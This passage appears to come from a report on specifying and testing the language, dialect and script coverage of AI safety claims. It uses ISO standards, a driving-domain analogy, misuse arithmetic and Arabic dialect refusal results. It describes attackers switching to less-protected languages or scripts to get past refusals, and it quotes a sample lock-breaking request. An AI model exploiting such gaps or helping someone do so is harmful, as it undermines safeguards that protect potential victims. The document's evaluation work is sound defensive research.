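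AraSafe, an Arabic safety test that Mustafa and Wu examine, shows why it helps to describe the writers. Its 12,000 prompts came from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but roughly two-thirds of those speakers came from Egypt. A developer could truthfully write "Arabic: tested with prompts by native speakers from eight countries", and a reader in Casablanca would still have little idea how many of the writers shared her dialect. The entry would need to give both the writers' countries and the variety they wrote in, because an Egyptian may write in Egyptian or in Standard Arabic.

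Data statements describe one dataset at a time, whereas Mustafa and Wu score 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety, on the same scale. Each benchmark gets 0, 1 or 2 on nine dimensions, such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts and whether the makers report results for each language. Mustafa and Wu focus mainly on languages that lack digital text, safety tests or research institutions. Such languages can have many speakers. Researchers commonly class Bengali as "low-resource", for example, despite its roughly 230 million native speakers.

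One of the nine covers dialect and code-mixing. A benchmark scores 0 if it tests only the standard variety, even if its makers mention dialects in passing. It scores 1 if it covers some variation and 2 if it varies dialect or mixing systematically. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks score 0, six score 1 and three score 2. The average of 0.44 is the lowest of the nine, and the highest is 1.44, for reporting results by language. Makers of safety tests have made some progress towards the list view, but most have hardly begun to record variation within each language.

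Based on this pattern, Mustafa and Wu recommend something close to the attribute view. They want benchmark makers to treat dialect and code-mixing as core test conditions, include colloquial and mixed inputs where feasible, and report those results separately. They consider reporting what an evaluation covers as important as reporting how well a model did on it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that better benchmark design makes deployed systems safer, so the case for recording attributes still depends on direct evidence that safety differs between varieties.

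The paper's scale is less detailed than its advice. CSRT, a set of attack prompts that mix languages, scored a 2 for mixing, but a benchmark that systematically compared dialects could also score a 2 without containing any mixed sentences. Someone choosing a test for romanized Urdu with English nouns would need to know whether a 2 reflects dialect or mixing. An attribute statement would list the two separately.

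### Disputed borders

A critic can object that dialects have no clear borders, so a claim about "Deccani" or "Gulf Arabic" is no easier to check than one about "Urdu". ISO concedes much of this in Part 2. Belonging to a dialect can be a matter of degree, and some ways of speaking meet every criterion for two dialects at once. The borders of varieties can be hard to establish, and specialists often debate how many dialects a language has, what to call them and where they end.

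Borders between whole languages are also disputed, which weakens the objection as an argument for a plain list. Under ISO's vocabulary, varieties can count as one language because their speakers understand each other or because of a social and political judgement. Hindi and Urdu would probably count as one language by mutual understanding alone, but ISO 639 lists them separately. It also separates Panjabi (*pan*) from Western Panjabi (*pnb*), though some speakers see no real difference between them. BCP 47 takes its languages, and these judgements, from ISO 639, so anyone who writes a BCP 47 tag adopts them.

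ISO replies that overlap does not invalidate the varieties, and that a writer can cite a scholarly work that identifies a little-known or disputed dialect. A developer making a safety claim can do something simpler and record what it can observe. It may be impossible to settle whether the romanized burglary request is Hindi or Urdu, and a list of codes would force the developer to choose. An entry that reads "Hindi or Urdu, in Latin letters, by writers from Lahore and Delhi" is accurate either way, and a reader can tell whether it describes her.

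This reply works very well for script, which a program can check, and fairly well for mixing. It works less well for dialect and register, where two people may label the same prompt differently. The little evidence on agreement is not encouraging. A second rater rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's study, and the two raters' agreement on dialect and code-mixing was only 0.21 on a version of Cohen's kappa. That may understate how well people can label prompts, since judging how thoroughly a benchmark covers dialects is harder than marking one prompt as casual. Mustafa and Wu attribute most of the disagreement to vague score definitions, which they then sharpened, but they report no new agreement figure. A developer who labels prompts by register should therefore publish its definition, a few example prompts and some measure of how often two labellers agreed.

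### Unstated attributes

Longer descriptions still leave things out. ISO says that in practice people describe a few relevant dimensions and assume default values for the rest, "perhaps tacitly". Someone reading "Urdu, Latin script, Pakistan" may not notice the unstated assumption that the text is typed by fluent adults. A critic could reasonably say that such an entry is more misleading than plain "Urdu", because its detail suggests that the developer thought of everything.

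ISO's remedy in Part 3 is to mark any dimension missing from a description as "unspecified" or "unknown", or to state prominently what an omission means, for instance that all the writers are native speakers. A developer could begin its coverage statement with a sentence such as "Unless an entry says otherwise, the prompts are typed, recent and by fluent writers", and then list only the exceptions. Readers could also tell from that sentence that nobody tested learners' Urdu.

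ISO also calls for a label on any value that the describer assumed or inferred, as in "Bavarian (certainty: inferred)". Coverage statements already use "inferred" in a different sense. In ISO's sense, "Deccani (inferred)" means that someone tested these prompts and believes them to be Deccani. In a coverage statement, it would mean that nobody tested Deccani and the developer expects the results to carry over. Writing "dialect label unconfirmed" for the first sense would avoid the confusion.

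Another of ISO's labels, "imitated", is for writing that deliberately uses a variety other than the writer's own. It would apply when an evaluator from Islamabad writes prompts in what he takes to be Hyderabadi speech, and arguably when a language model generates "casual Urdu" for a test. Such prompts may overuse a few well-known words like *nakko* and miss the rest of the dialect.

A developer could mark five dimensions "unspecified" in every entry, which would make the document longer without describing the varieties any better. Readers would still learn what the developer had not recorded, and a language code alone does not show that.

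### The number of combinations

The remaining objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Urdu alone has 24, given two scripts, three regions, two registers, and mixed or unmixed text. Three values on each of ISO's eight dimensions would give 6,561 combinations for every language. No developer will test all of these, and the cost of testing even a useful share is a serious problem for any claim that extends beyond the tested forms.

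Describing a variety by its attributes does not require testing every combination of them. The developer lists the combinations it tested, however few, and marks the others as inferred or excluded. ISO accepts that indicating every dimension is not always possible or relevant, and it treats the need to recognise a particular variety as an empirical question that also depends on the application. Defenders of the plain list take a similar view when they ask for proof that an extra entry changes the safety result, but the two sides disagree about what to do before that proof exists. Labelling a prompt's script and register takes little work compared with writing new prompts, so it seems sensible to label generously and be selective about adding tests.

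Developers could shorten the results by giving one score for each script, region and register, and one each for mixed and unmixed text. That makes nine scores for Urdu instead of 24, but it can hide a failure. Suppose a developer runs ten harmful prompts in each of the 24 combinations, and the assistant refuses all of them except the ten in casual, mixed, romanized Urdu from Hyderabad. The overall refusal rate is 230 out of 240, or about 96%. The lowest of the nine scores is Hyderabad's, at 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. A Hyderabadi student who writes this way could not tell from the nine scores that the assistant failed on every prompt written like his.

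The developer can avoid this by publishing the lowest-scoring combination beside the nine scores, as Yong and colleagues recommend for the lowest-scoring language. With only ten prompts in each combination, however, one or two chance failures could make an ordinary combination look like the worst. Larger samples would help, but the developer can collect them for only some of the 24 combinations. To choose those, it needs to know how people write to the assistant, and it can't learn that from a language tag or the eight dimensions.

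## The case for specifying language like a vehicle's operating conditions

Engineers who build automated vehicles separate two descriptions that developers of chat assistants tend to combine. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions the vehicle is designed for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The target operational domain (TOD) describes the conditions where someone plans to use it, such as the streets of Leeds in November. A buyer can compare the two to see which planned conditions the design doesn't cover. Supporters of this approach want the same two descriptions for language, one of the inputs an assistant is meant to handle and one of what people will actually type.

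### How engineers write down a vehicle's limits

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the main international standard for operational design domains (ODDs). It applies mostly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale, which drive themselves only under stated conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits. Saying that a model "refuses harmful requests" without stating a language is like a level 5 claim, because it implies that the model does so in every language.

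ISO divides operating conditions into three branches.

| Branch | What it contains | An attribute with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things fixed in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and signs | Lanes at least 3.7 metres wide |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and data connections | Rain up to 10 millimetres an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including other traffic and the vehicle itself | A top speed of 40 km/h in rain |

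The limits in the last column come from examples for different vehicles. Each branch splits into attributes and then sub-attributes, so light rain comes under rainfall, rainfall under weather, and weather under environmental conditions. Language appears in one small part of the scenery branch, where an author may classify road signs by the language of their text.

Rainfall is an example of an operating condition that can be given a precise limit. The British Standards Institution (BSI) suggests bands in its *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). Light rain is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate rain goes up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. BSI also requires a statement of the period and area behind the figure, such as a one-minute average at a rain gauge, because rain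 can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. One of its examples comes from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. That vehicle's ODD allowed rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, which covers all light and moderate rain and the bottom of the heavy band. An operator with a gauge could use that limit to tell whether the vehicle should be out, but could not do so if the ODD said only that the vehicle "copes with rain".

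The 2020 document was PAS 1883, a "publicly available specification", which BSI can produce faster than a full British Standard. Its content informed ISO 34503. The 2025 edition of PAS 1883 is a guide to applying that ISO standard, with more examples and without the material that the ISO standard replaced (BSI, 2025). Citations of PAS 1883 should therefore give the year, since the 2020 edition sets requirements and the 2025 edition gives advice.

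ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, has worked on a companion format called OpenODD, which lets a computer read an ODD and check whether a given test falls inside it. According to its concept document, people often misuse the term by speaking of a "day ODD" and a "night ODD", when a driving feature has one ODD that includes both. For an assistant, that means one ODD covering both Hindi and Urdu, which suits people who switch between them within a conversation.

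Manufacturers share a vocabulary of attributes, but each operational design domain (ODD) is specific to one system and can change when engineers change a sensor. Similarly, an AI assistant's language ODD may shrink if its developer adds a filter that can process only Arabic script, even though the underlying model is the same.

### Attempts to carry the idea to language models

Few people have applied ODDs to language models, and none of the work discussed here appears to treat dialect, script or language mixing as an operating condition.

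*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) comes closest to a definition, equating the operational design domain (ODD) with the range of permitted inputs. In one example, a cake recipe sent to an assistant that troubleshoots internet connections is outside the range because of its subject. Another example has a measurable limit. A model reads a description of coin flips and works out which side is up, and a description with too many flips counts as out of domain. Flips are easy to count, but specifying an ODD is often far from trivial, according to the same work.

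*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general, including models that handle both images and text. It notes that nobody had extended the idea beyond automotive attributes such as roads and weather, and criticises most assessments of algorithms for ignoring the conditions of use.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents that run on language models, develops the idea further with the example of a hospital robot. The robot may be able to drive down a crowded corridor, but hospital policy bars it at certain hours, so the corridor is outside its operational design domain (ODD) at those times. If it goes there anyway, every safety guarantee that depends on the ODD no longer holds, however well it drives. Similarly,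 a model may write fluent Urdu and still be outside its ODD, because the developer has no evidence that it is safe in Urdu. The paper's examples are physical, though, and it offers no way to decide which inputs count as Urdu.

### What the assistant will meet

The TOD for the pharmacy assistant in Lahore would include Urdu in both scripts, Punjabi, and many English names for medicines. It describes the pharmacy's customers, so it is the same for every assistant the firm might buy. ISO similarly expects a city council ordering a driverless service to write down the conditions and ask manufacturers to meet them.

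This divides the work sensibly. The developer publishes a single ODD, and each firm that builds on the model writes its own TOD and checks whether the ODD covers it. Where it doesn't, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. The pharmacy, for example, could commission its own tests in romanized Urdu or have a pharmacist read those messages.

ISO's third term, the current operational domain, means the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The vehicle compares these with its ODD as it drives. If it is about to leave the ODD, it should ask a person to take over, switch to a reduced mode, or stop safely. For an assistant, the current conditions are the latest message and the conversation so far. An assistant whose ODD excludes romanized Urdu could pass a message written in it to a pharmacist, answer questions about opening hours but not doses, or ask the customer to write in the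 Arabic script.

The analogy is weaker here in two respects. ISO expects the vehicle to predict early that it will leave its operating conditions, and rain clouds usually give some warning. A customer can change script from one message to the next, so the assistant has to check every message, and it may well mistake romanized Urdu for Hindi. Stopping is also a less reliable remedy. A stopped car is usually safer than one driving blind, but a customer who asks what to do about an overdose and is told to write in another script is still in danger. A developer who excludes a language variety should therefore state what the assistant will do when someone uses it.

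### Including, excluding and saying nothing

BSI's 2020 examples use statements that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", followed by exceptions. For example, one vehicle may use motorways except in rain. BSI observes that a checklist is easier to fill in, but that sentences can express dependencies like this one, which a checklist can miss. A similar statement for an assistant might be "We allow English words in Urdu messages, except when the message is in Latin letters."

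Prose descriptions can also leave out limits. The Capri checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the written version of the same ODD lists both as allowed without the depth limit. An operator who read only the written version could send the vehicle into deep water. A developer could make the same mistake by writing "Urdu: Arabic script only" in a table and "safe in Urdu" in the summary.

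Whoever writes an ODD also has to decide how to treat attributes it doesn't mention. ASAM wants every attribute in the chosen vocabulary to be either inside or outside the ODD, and a developer can achieve this with a default. A permissive definition includes anything the author doesn't exclude, while a restrictive one excludes anything the author doesn't include. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, which supports a restrictive default for languages. The sentence "All languages not listed are excluded" would then settle the status of nearly 8,000 entries in ISO 639 Set 3.

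ASAM accepts that no vocabulary of attributes will be exhaustive, so an operational design domain (ODD) can only be complete relative to a vocabulary, and the developer has to name the one it used. For language, "ISO 639 Set 3 for languages and ISO 15924 for scripts" would be enough, and would show readers that the developer had not considered register.

An operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions a system was designed for, which may include some the developer never tested. A coverage statement must also separate the conditions the developer tested from those it inferred were covered.

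For places, ISO instead counts everything in a named zone as inside the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it. A zone can be a whole region or state. By analogy, a developer who claims that an assistant is safe "for users in Morocco" is claiming that it is safe in Moroccan Arabic, the Amazigh languages and French, and in Arabic written in Latin letters. A developer who had only Standard Arabic in mind would have to write the exclusions down.

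### Answering for everything under a name

The most useful rule for language concerns how general a term the author chooses. ISO lets whoever writes the operational design domain (ODD) choose the level of detail, so a manufacturer may write "rainfall" or the more specific "light rain". But an author who picks the more general attribute "shall ensure that all the predefined subattributes are also within the ODD definition", including those the definition never mentions. BSI's 2020 edition similarly required the author to comply with all the sub-attributes.

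ISO adds that the author must write a detailed ODD if the system needs one. Its example is a vehicle that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour. The manufacturer should specify that limit in the ODD, because "rainfall" alone would also include heavy rain and cloudbursts.

For language, a developer who names a group of varieties would answer for every variety that the vocabulary lists under that name. If the vocabulary is ISO 639 Set 3, the claim "refuses harmful requests in Arabic" covers all 28 languages that Set 3 lists under Arabic. If the assistant then helps someone who asks in Moroccan Arabic how to break a lock (*Kifash nherres l-qfel?*), that failure counts against the claim, even if the developer meant only the Arabic used in newspapers.

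In a plain list, "Arabic: tested" leaves a reader in Casablanca to guess whether the claim covers Moroccan Arabic. Under the abstraction rule, the same entry covers every variety of Arabic, so a vague entry is the most demanding claim a developer can make. This gives developers a reason to be specific without anyone having to check their good faith.

The rule applies to statements about where a system is meant to work, not to records of tests. Anthropic's list of seven test languages for Claude Fable 5.1 includes "Arabic" to report what its evaluators did. If Anthropic used the same list as the scope of a safety claim, it would be answerable for the system's safety in Moroccan Arabic too.

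A developer who has tested only Standard Arabic could write *arb*, or could write "Arabic" and exclude the other 27 languages that the term covers. Both claims have the same scope, but a reader in Casablanca is more likely to notice an exclusion that names Moroccan Arabic than to know what *arb* leaves out. A developer who writes "Arabic" without exclusions needs evidence or an argument for each of the 27.

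ISO requires authors to specify which attributes informed the tests and to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they defined, but it doesn't say that every sub-attribute needs its own test. In a coverage statement, the developer could mark some of the 28 as tested and others as inferred, with a reason for each inference. The developer could not leave any out without comment.

Testing all 28 varieties would take relatively few prompts. Suppose the objective is that the assistant complies with fewer than one harmful request in fifty, and the prompts are a fair sample of harmful requests in each variety. If the true failure rate were exactly one in fifty, the chance of 149 refusals in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5%. So 149 prompts with no failures would support the claim for one variety at the 95% confidence level, and 28 varieties would need 4,172 prompts,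 about a sixth of the number in one language edition of AILuminate. A few failures would raise that number, but finding native speakers of all 28 who can write the prompts and judge the answers would probably be harder than running enough prompts.

The word "predefined" limits what the rule can do. Set 3 lists nothing under Urdu or Hindi, so a developer who names Urdu would be responsible for Urdu but not for any particular form of it. The rule would be strict about Arabic but would barely distinguish the burglary request in Arabic script from the same request in Latin letters. Developers would need a vocabulary that also lists scripts and registers under each language, perhaps built on the dimensions in ISO 21636. ISO allows authors to add attributes if they justify where the new ones go and don't contradict the existing ones.

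Language also fits awkwardly into a hierarchy. Neither script nor dialect belongs under the other, and Deccani in Latin letters would need a place under both. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs in general call for something broader than tree-like structures. But the rule works without a tree if developers restate it to say that a claim covers every value of any attribute its author leaves open. Of the 24 combinations of script, region, register and mixing for Urdu, a claim about "Urdu" covers all 24, "Urdu in Latin letters" covers 12, and "casual Urdu in Latin letters" covers 6.

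The abstraction rule treats omissions more strictly than ISO 21636, whose "unspecified" label only marks missing information. Under the rule, a developer who leaves the register unspecified commits to covering both formal and casual Urdu. The label works for describing test data, but the rule is better suited to claims about what those data support.

The rule does reward narrow claims. A developer could promise safety only in formal Standard Arabic and still sell the assistant across North Africa. But the developer also wants to claim a wide scope, and a buyer with a target operational domain (TOD) would see at once that the claim doesn't cover most of the customers. Neither check protects people who use a free assistant directly, because no buyer compares the claim with a TOD on their behalf.

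### Boundaries without a rain gauge

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, partly to prevent misunderstandings and partly because the vehicle has to detect whether it is still inside its ODD. A boundary that software can't check is of little use while the system is running. Script is easy to measure, since a program can test whether, say, nine in ten letters are Arabic. The share of English words in an Urdu message is harder to measure, because the developer has to decide whether "doctor", which Urdu borrowed long ago, counts as English. ISO also allows time limits, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. An assistant's ODD could similarly allow one romanized message in a conversation otherwise in the Arabic script.

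Language has few physical measures, but an ODD for it can still be useful, because vehicle standards already rely on human judgement for some conditions. BSI found snowfall difficult to measure in a meaningful way, so its 2020 edition grades snow by how far a person judges that they can see: light above one kilometre, moderate down to half a kilometre, and heavy below that. A developer can likewise have people grade register, or how casual a sentence is, against its published definition. The comparison is imperfect, because people judging visibility share a scale in kilometres, while Mustafa and Wu's two raters barely agreed on how well benchmarks covered dialect and mixing. Where graders can't agree, the abstraction rule applies. If a developer can't reliably tell casual Urdu from formal, it can't use register as a limit, and its claim has to cover both.

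### Tests on both sides of the line

ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. Tests outside are included because people will try to use a system beyond its ODD, where an automated vehicle should refuse to engage. Suppose an assistant's ODD is Urdu in the Arabic script with up to a fifth of the words in English. Tests inside it would use ordinary messages of that kind. Tests at the boundary would include ten-word messages with two or three English words, and conversations that switch from the Arabic script to Latin letters in the third message.

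To test the assistant outside its ODD, evaluators would send the romanized burglary request, but a refusal alone would not show whether the assistant refused because it recognised a burglary or because it recognised text outside its ODD. To distinguish the two, they would also send a harmless romanized question, such as when the shop opens. If the assistant answers it as though nothing were unusual, it has not detected that it left its ODD.

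The nearest published test of this kind limits assistants by subject rather than by language. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested, in several languages, whether assistants built for one job accept the queries that belong to it and refuse the rest. Every model it evaluated fell well short, including the strongest. Short additions to the prompt that pointed the model back to the user's query or to its own instructions substantially improved refusals without retraining. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to test whether an instruction such as "reply only to Urdu in the Arabic script" holds.

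ISO also requires comparing the tests with the ODD to see how much of the declared domain the tests cover. For language, this means counting test prompts by script, region, register and language mixing. If part of the declared domain has no prompts, the claim about that part is either an inference or a mistake.

ASAM also wants to record exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs in use, so that engineers can weight test results accordingly. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 harmful prompts in Urdu, 900 in the Arabic script and 100 in Latin letters. The assistant refuses 99% of the Arabic-script prompts and 90% of the Latin-letter ones, for an overall refusal rate of 98.1%. If 70% of the harmful requests in Lahore arrive in Latin letters, the expected refusal rate there is 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 90, or 92.7%. The share of harmful requests that succeed nearly quadruples, from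 1.9% to 7.3%, although the assistant refuses requests in each script at the same rate as in the test.

That 70% is a useful weight only while people keep writing the way they do now. Vehicle engineers can make the same assumption about rain, since a car that handles rain badly doesn't make it rain harder. But a burglar who finds that writing in Latin letters works will do it every time.

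## The case that no list can bound a claim about misuse

The 92.7% refusal rate expected in Lahore is an average over everyone who writes there, but a burglar who deliberately switches to Latin letters faces the 90% rate every time. If the assistant refuses even less often in a form of writing that nobody in Lahore uses, he can switch to that.

Sceptics about language lists can turn this into a general argument:

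1. An ordinary user writes in her own language, in the form she is used to.
2. A hostile user looks for the form that gets him the most help.
3. The assistant will respond in any form the model understands, whether or not the developer listed it.
4. A claim about misuse is therefore only as strong as the least protected form the model understands.

The developer's list does not affect these steps. Readers can learn from it what the developer tested, but publishing it does not change how the model responds.

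### Ordinary use and misuse

Developers often combine two claims in one sentence. The ordinary-use claim is that the assistant responds safely to people who are not trying to defeat its safeguards, such as a customer who asks about an overdose or an angry teenager who asks how to get into a neighbour's house and gives up when the assistant refuses. The misuse claim is that the assistant will not give real help to someone who wants to do harm and keeps trying.

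The two claims need different arithmetic. For ordinary use, the developer weights each form's failure rate by its share of requests, as in Lahore. For misuse, the developer takes the worst failure rate among all the forms the model understands. Suppose evaluators add a third, undeclared form to the Lahore figures:

| Form | Share of harmful requests in Lahore | Share of those the assistant helps with |
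|---|---|---|
| Urdu, Arabic script | 30% | 1% |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 70% | 10% |
| An undeclared form | 0% | 40% |

The ordinary-use failure rate is still 7.3%, because the undeclared form carries no weight. The misuse figure is 40%.

Even the highest failure rate for any single form can understate the risk, because a person can try more than once. If ten forms each let through 2% of harmful requests and the failures were independent, someone who tried all ten would have about an 18% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The failures probably aren't independent, so the true figure would lie between 2% and 18%. Repeated attempts in English raise the same problem, but an attempt in another form may differ more from the last one than another attempt in English would.

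Judging a model by its weakest language makes more sense for some harms than for others. Few burglars will try several languages, and they can learn about locks from a web search anyway, so a developer could reasonably accept an average across languages for burglary. One successful chemical attack could kill many people, and the few who would attempt one may be patient enough to try many languages.

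### Who benefits from an exclusion

If a developer excludes Moroccan Arabic from a claim about ordinary use, a reader in Casablanca can choose another product, and a firm that wants to serve her can commission its own tests. The same exclusion in a claim about misuse does nothing for someone whose home is burgled with the model's help, because the victim never read the claim and could not control which language the burglar used.

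Meta's model card for Llama 4 lists twelve supported languages, which is a sensible scope for a claim about ordinary use. But Meta pre-trained the model on 200 languages, and a claim about misuse also has to cover the other 188 to the extent that the model learned them.

A developer can make an exclusion effective by blocking undeclared inputs, which challenges step 3 of the argument. A gate in front of the assistant would pass only inputs in the declared forms. The gate's task is easier than the assistant's, because it only needs to recognise a few forms and can reject any input it is unsure about. A developer who tests both the declared forms and the gate could then defend a misuse claim with a short list.

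This claim would take a lot of work to defend. Hostile users will look for the gate's mistakes too, so the gate needs its own adversarial tests. A strict gate also rejects ordinary customers. If the pharmacy receives 5,000 messages a day and the gate wrongly rejects 2% of them, it rejects 100 legitimate messages a day, many from customers who mix English into their Urdu. If the assistant reads documents and web pages, which may be in any language, the gate has to check those as well. Meta releases Llama 4 for anyone to download, so whoever runs a copy decides whether it has a gate.

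### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks how far testing should extend for weapons and advanced cyber risks, where the worst-case argument is most persuasive. It does not propose blocking. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. The Forum reports emerging evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, but says it is unclear whether the model, the filters around it or both are responsible.

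It wants evaluators to choose languages according to risk. The criteria are the number of speakers, the diversity of language families and scripts, whether a language is low-resource, threat activity in the region, and how likely adversaries are to exploit weaker safety coverage. The Forum then suggests three tiers:

| Tier | Languages | What the tier provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A high-priority set, chosen by speakers, presence of risk actors, family and script diversity, and available resources | "Full capability" |
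| 2 | Additional languages | "Basic capability" |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

"Full capability" seems to mean a complete set of evaluations, though the brief doesn't define it. The Forum also doesn't name the languages in any tier or set a standard for the floor. One developer could put eight languages in the top tier and another forty, and both would be following the advice. A coverage statement that uses the tiers therefore has to list the languages in each and define the floor.

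The criteria also conflict. Available resources help a language into the top tier, so languages with little test material tend to end up in the bottom one, where safeguards are likely to be weakest. The Forum wants broader coverage in adversarial testing, which would help, but the brief doesn't specify how much broader. A developer who followed this advice would have two lists, a shorter one for ordinary use and a longer one for misuse, and should publish them separately.

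For these risks, the Forum's brief also puts less weight on whether a model follows its policy than on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the language, because the baseline is what a person could find by searching in that language, and the Forum wants evaluators to build such baselines. Some technical knowledge is mostly available in languages other than English, so English-only tests may also understate what a model can provide. The least protected form may therefore not be the most dangerous. A model that refuses slightly less often in a language with a rich technical literature could be a bigger problem than one that rarely refuses in a language where its answers are useless.

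Tests like this need people who are hard to find. The Forum wants native speakers to do the adversarial testing, and graders who are both fluent and expert in a field such as chemistry. Evaluators also have to check automated graders separately in each language, because joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute found that these graders diverged from human experts in several languages. Using translators adds a security risk, because the prompts may contain dangerous details.

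The Forum wants evaluators to report results by category of harm, the method used to elicit the behaviour, and how much the raters disagreed, as well as by language, dialect and script. Publishing all of this, including the worst score, is good practice for a claim about ordinary use, but for a misuse claim, a public table would help attackers by identifying the form with the worst score. The brief acknowledges part of this problem and proposes tiered access and review before publication. A developer could give the full breakdown to a government safety institute, fix the weaknesses it reveals, and then publish the figures.

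### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian companies adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), the signatories will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They can choose the tools and benchmarks, and the systems they test. They will work with local groups on evaluations for under-represented languages.

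The companies' stated aim concerns ordinary use. They "aspire to improve AI performance and high-quality experiences for users across the globe", according to the text quoted in Mint's *AI Summit* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* (2026) also describes the commitment as an effort to make AI systems effective across languages and cultures. A signatory could apparently keep the promise by measuring how well its model answers farming questions in Tamil, without testing what the model refuses. TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* adds that the commitments did not overtly mention the work on AI risks at earlier summits.

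Letting each company choose its subset of languages makes sense for ordinary use, because companies serve different markets. But it does little to support a claim about misuse, because a hostile user can write in a language outside the subset. The commitments are also voluntary, and The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, according to its note *India's AI Trajectory* (2026).

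### A boundary at what the model understands

The sceptical argument doesn't make every language equally relevant, because a form that the model can't understand is no use to an attacker, however weak the safeguards are there. A developer could therefore bound a misuse claim by what the model understands and commit to a minimum standard for everything else. The statement would have three parts: the forms that evaluators attacked and the results, the forms that the model understands but nobody attacked, and the minimum standard. The second part would need either an argument for each inference or a gate.

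The floor could be a rule that when the assistant cannot work out what a message is asking, it answers in a declared language and asks the user to rephrase. A developer could also screen the assistant's answers for the few most serious harms, whatever the language of the request. That screen would have to work in every language in which the model can write a useful answer, but those are probably fewer than the languages it can read.

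The word "understands" is difficult to apply because models understand languages to different degrees. A model that writes clumsy Deccani may follow a Deccani request perfectly well and reply in Urdu, so the developer has to measure comprehension rather than fluency. The list of pre-training languages is only a first guess. A model may have learned little from a listed language with only a few pages in the data, and it may follow an unlisted dialect because it resembles a listed one.

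Evaluators could test the reply by asking the model the same harmless questions, with known answers, in many varieties, from English to some it barely knows, and measuring how much real help it gives with harmful requests in each. If the reply is right, that help should shrink to nothing as the model's comprehension does. If the model still gives substantial harmful help in a variety where it scores no better than chance on the harmless questions, the boundary is in the wrong place. The choice of harmless questions matters, because a model might fail a long reading exercise and still understand a one-line request.

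The floor needs a different test, in which outsiders choose varieties the developer has not listed. Suppose they draw 59 at random from the 7,916 entries in ISO 639 Set 3 and the floor holds in all of them. By the same arithmetic as for the Arabic varieties, the developer could be 95% confident that the floor fails in fewer than 5% of entries. That could still be nearly 400 languages, and a hostile user could exploit any one of them.

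Limiting the claim to languages the model understands makes the number of test prompts more manageable. If the model understands 200 languages, the same 149 prompts for each come to 29,800, not many more than one language edition of AILuminate contains. That sample size assumes that real requests resemble the prompts. An adversary's requests won't, so the developer would also need people to attack the model in each language, and covering dialects, scripts and mixed-language inputs would multiply the work.

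The developer also has to reconsider which languages the claim covers for every new model. If the list of tested languages stays the same from one release to the next while the model learns to understand dozens more, the misuse claim gets weaker, even if the assistant passes every test.

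## Does safety evidence carry over to dialects and informal registers?

Testing every dialect a model understands is expensive, but a developer could avoid most of the cost if results in the standard form of a language predicted results in its dialects and in casual writing. To check this, researchers have to give the same model the same requests in each form, because otherwise differences in the results may come from differences in the requests. The largest such experiment is on Arabic.

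### The same requests in six kinds of Arabic

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Standard Arabic, mostly from existing safety tests, and had reviewers confirm that each one was harmful. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate every prompt into Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. They then gave all 49,620 versions to three models built for Arabic and to Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model. An automated grader, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and they counted the last two as failures. The table gives each model's failure rate, averaged with equal weight over eleven categories of harm.

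| Model | Standard Arabic | Five dialects | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8% to 8.3% | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% to 13.6% | +1.1 to +2.2 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% to 26.6% | +2.6 to +5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

ALLaM was about as safe in the dialects as in Standard Arabic, since its average change of −0.8 points is within the range of chance. Fanar and Karnak were reliably worse in the dialects, by 1.5 and 3.9 points on average. Qwen 3.8 was by far the safest model, but its failure rate rose the most in proportion, to between 2.6 and 4.5 times its Standard Arabic rate. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's Standard Arabic result, because adding a fifth to the failure rate would be about right for Karnak but much too little for Qwen.

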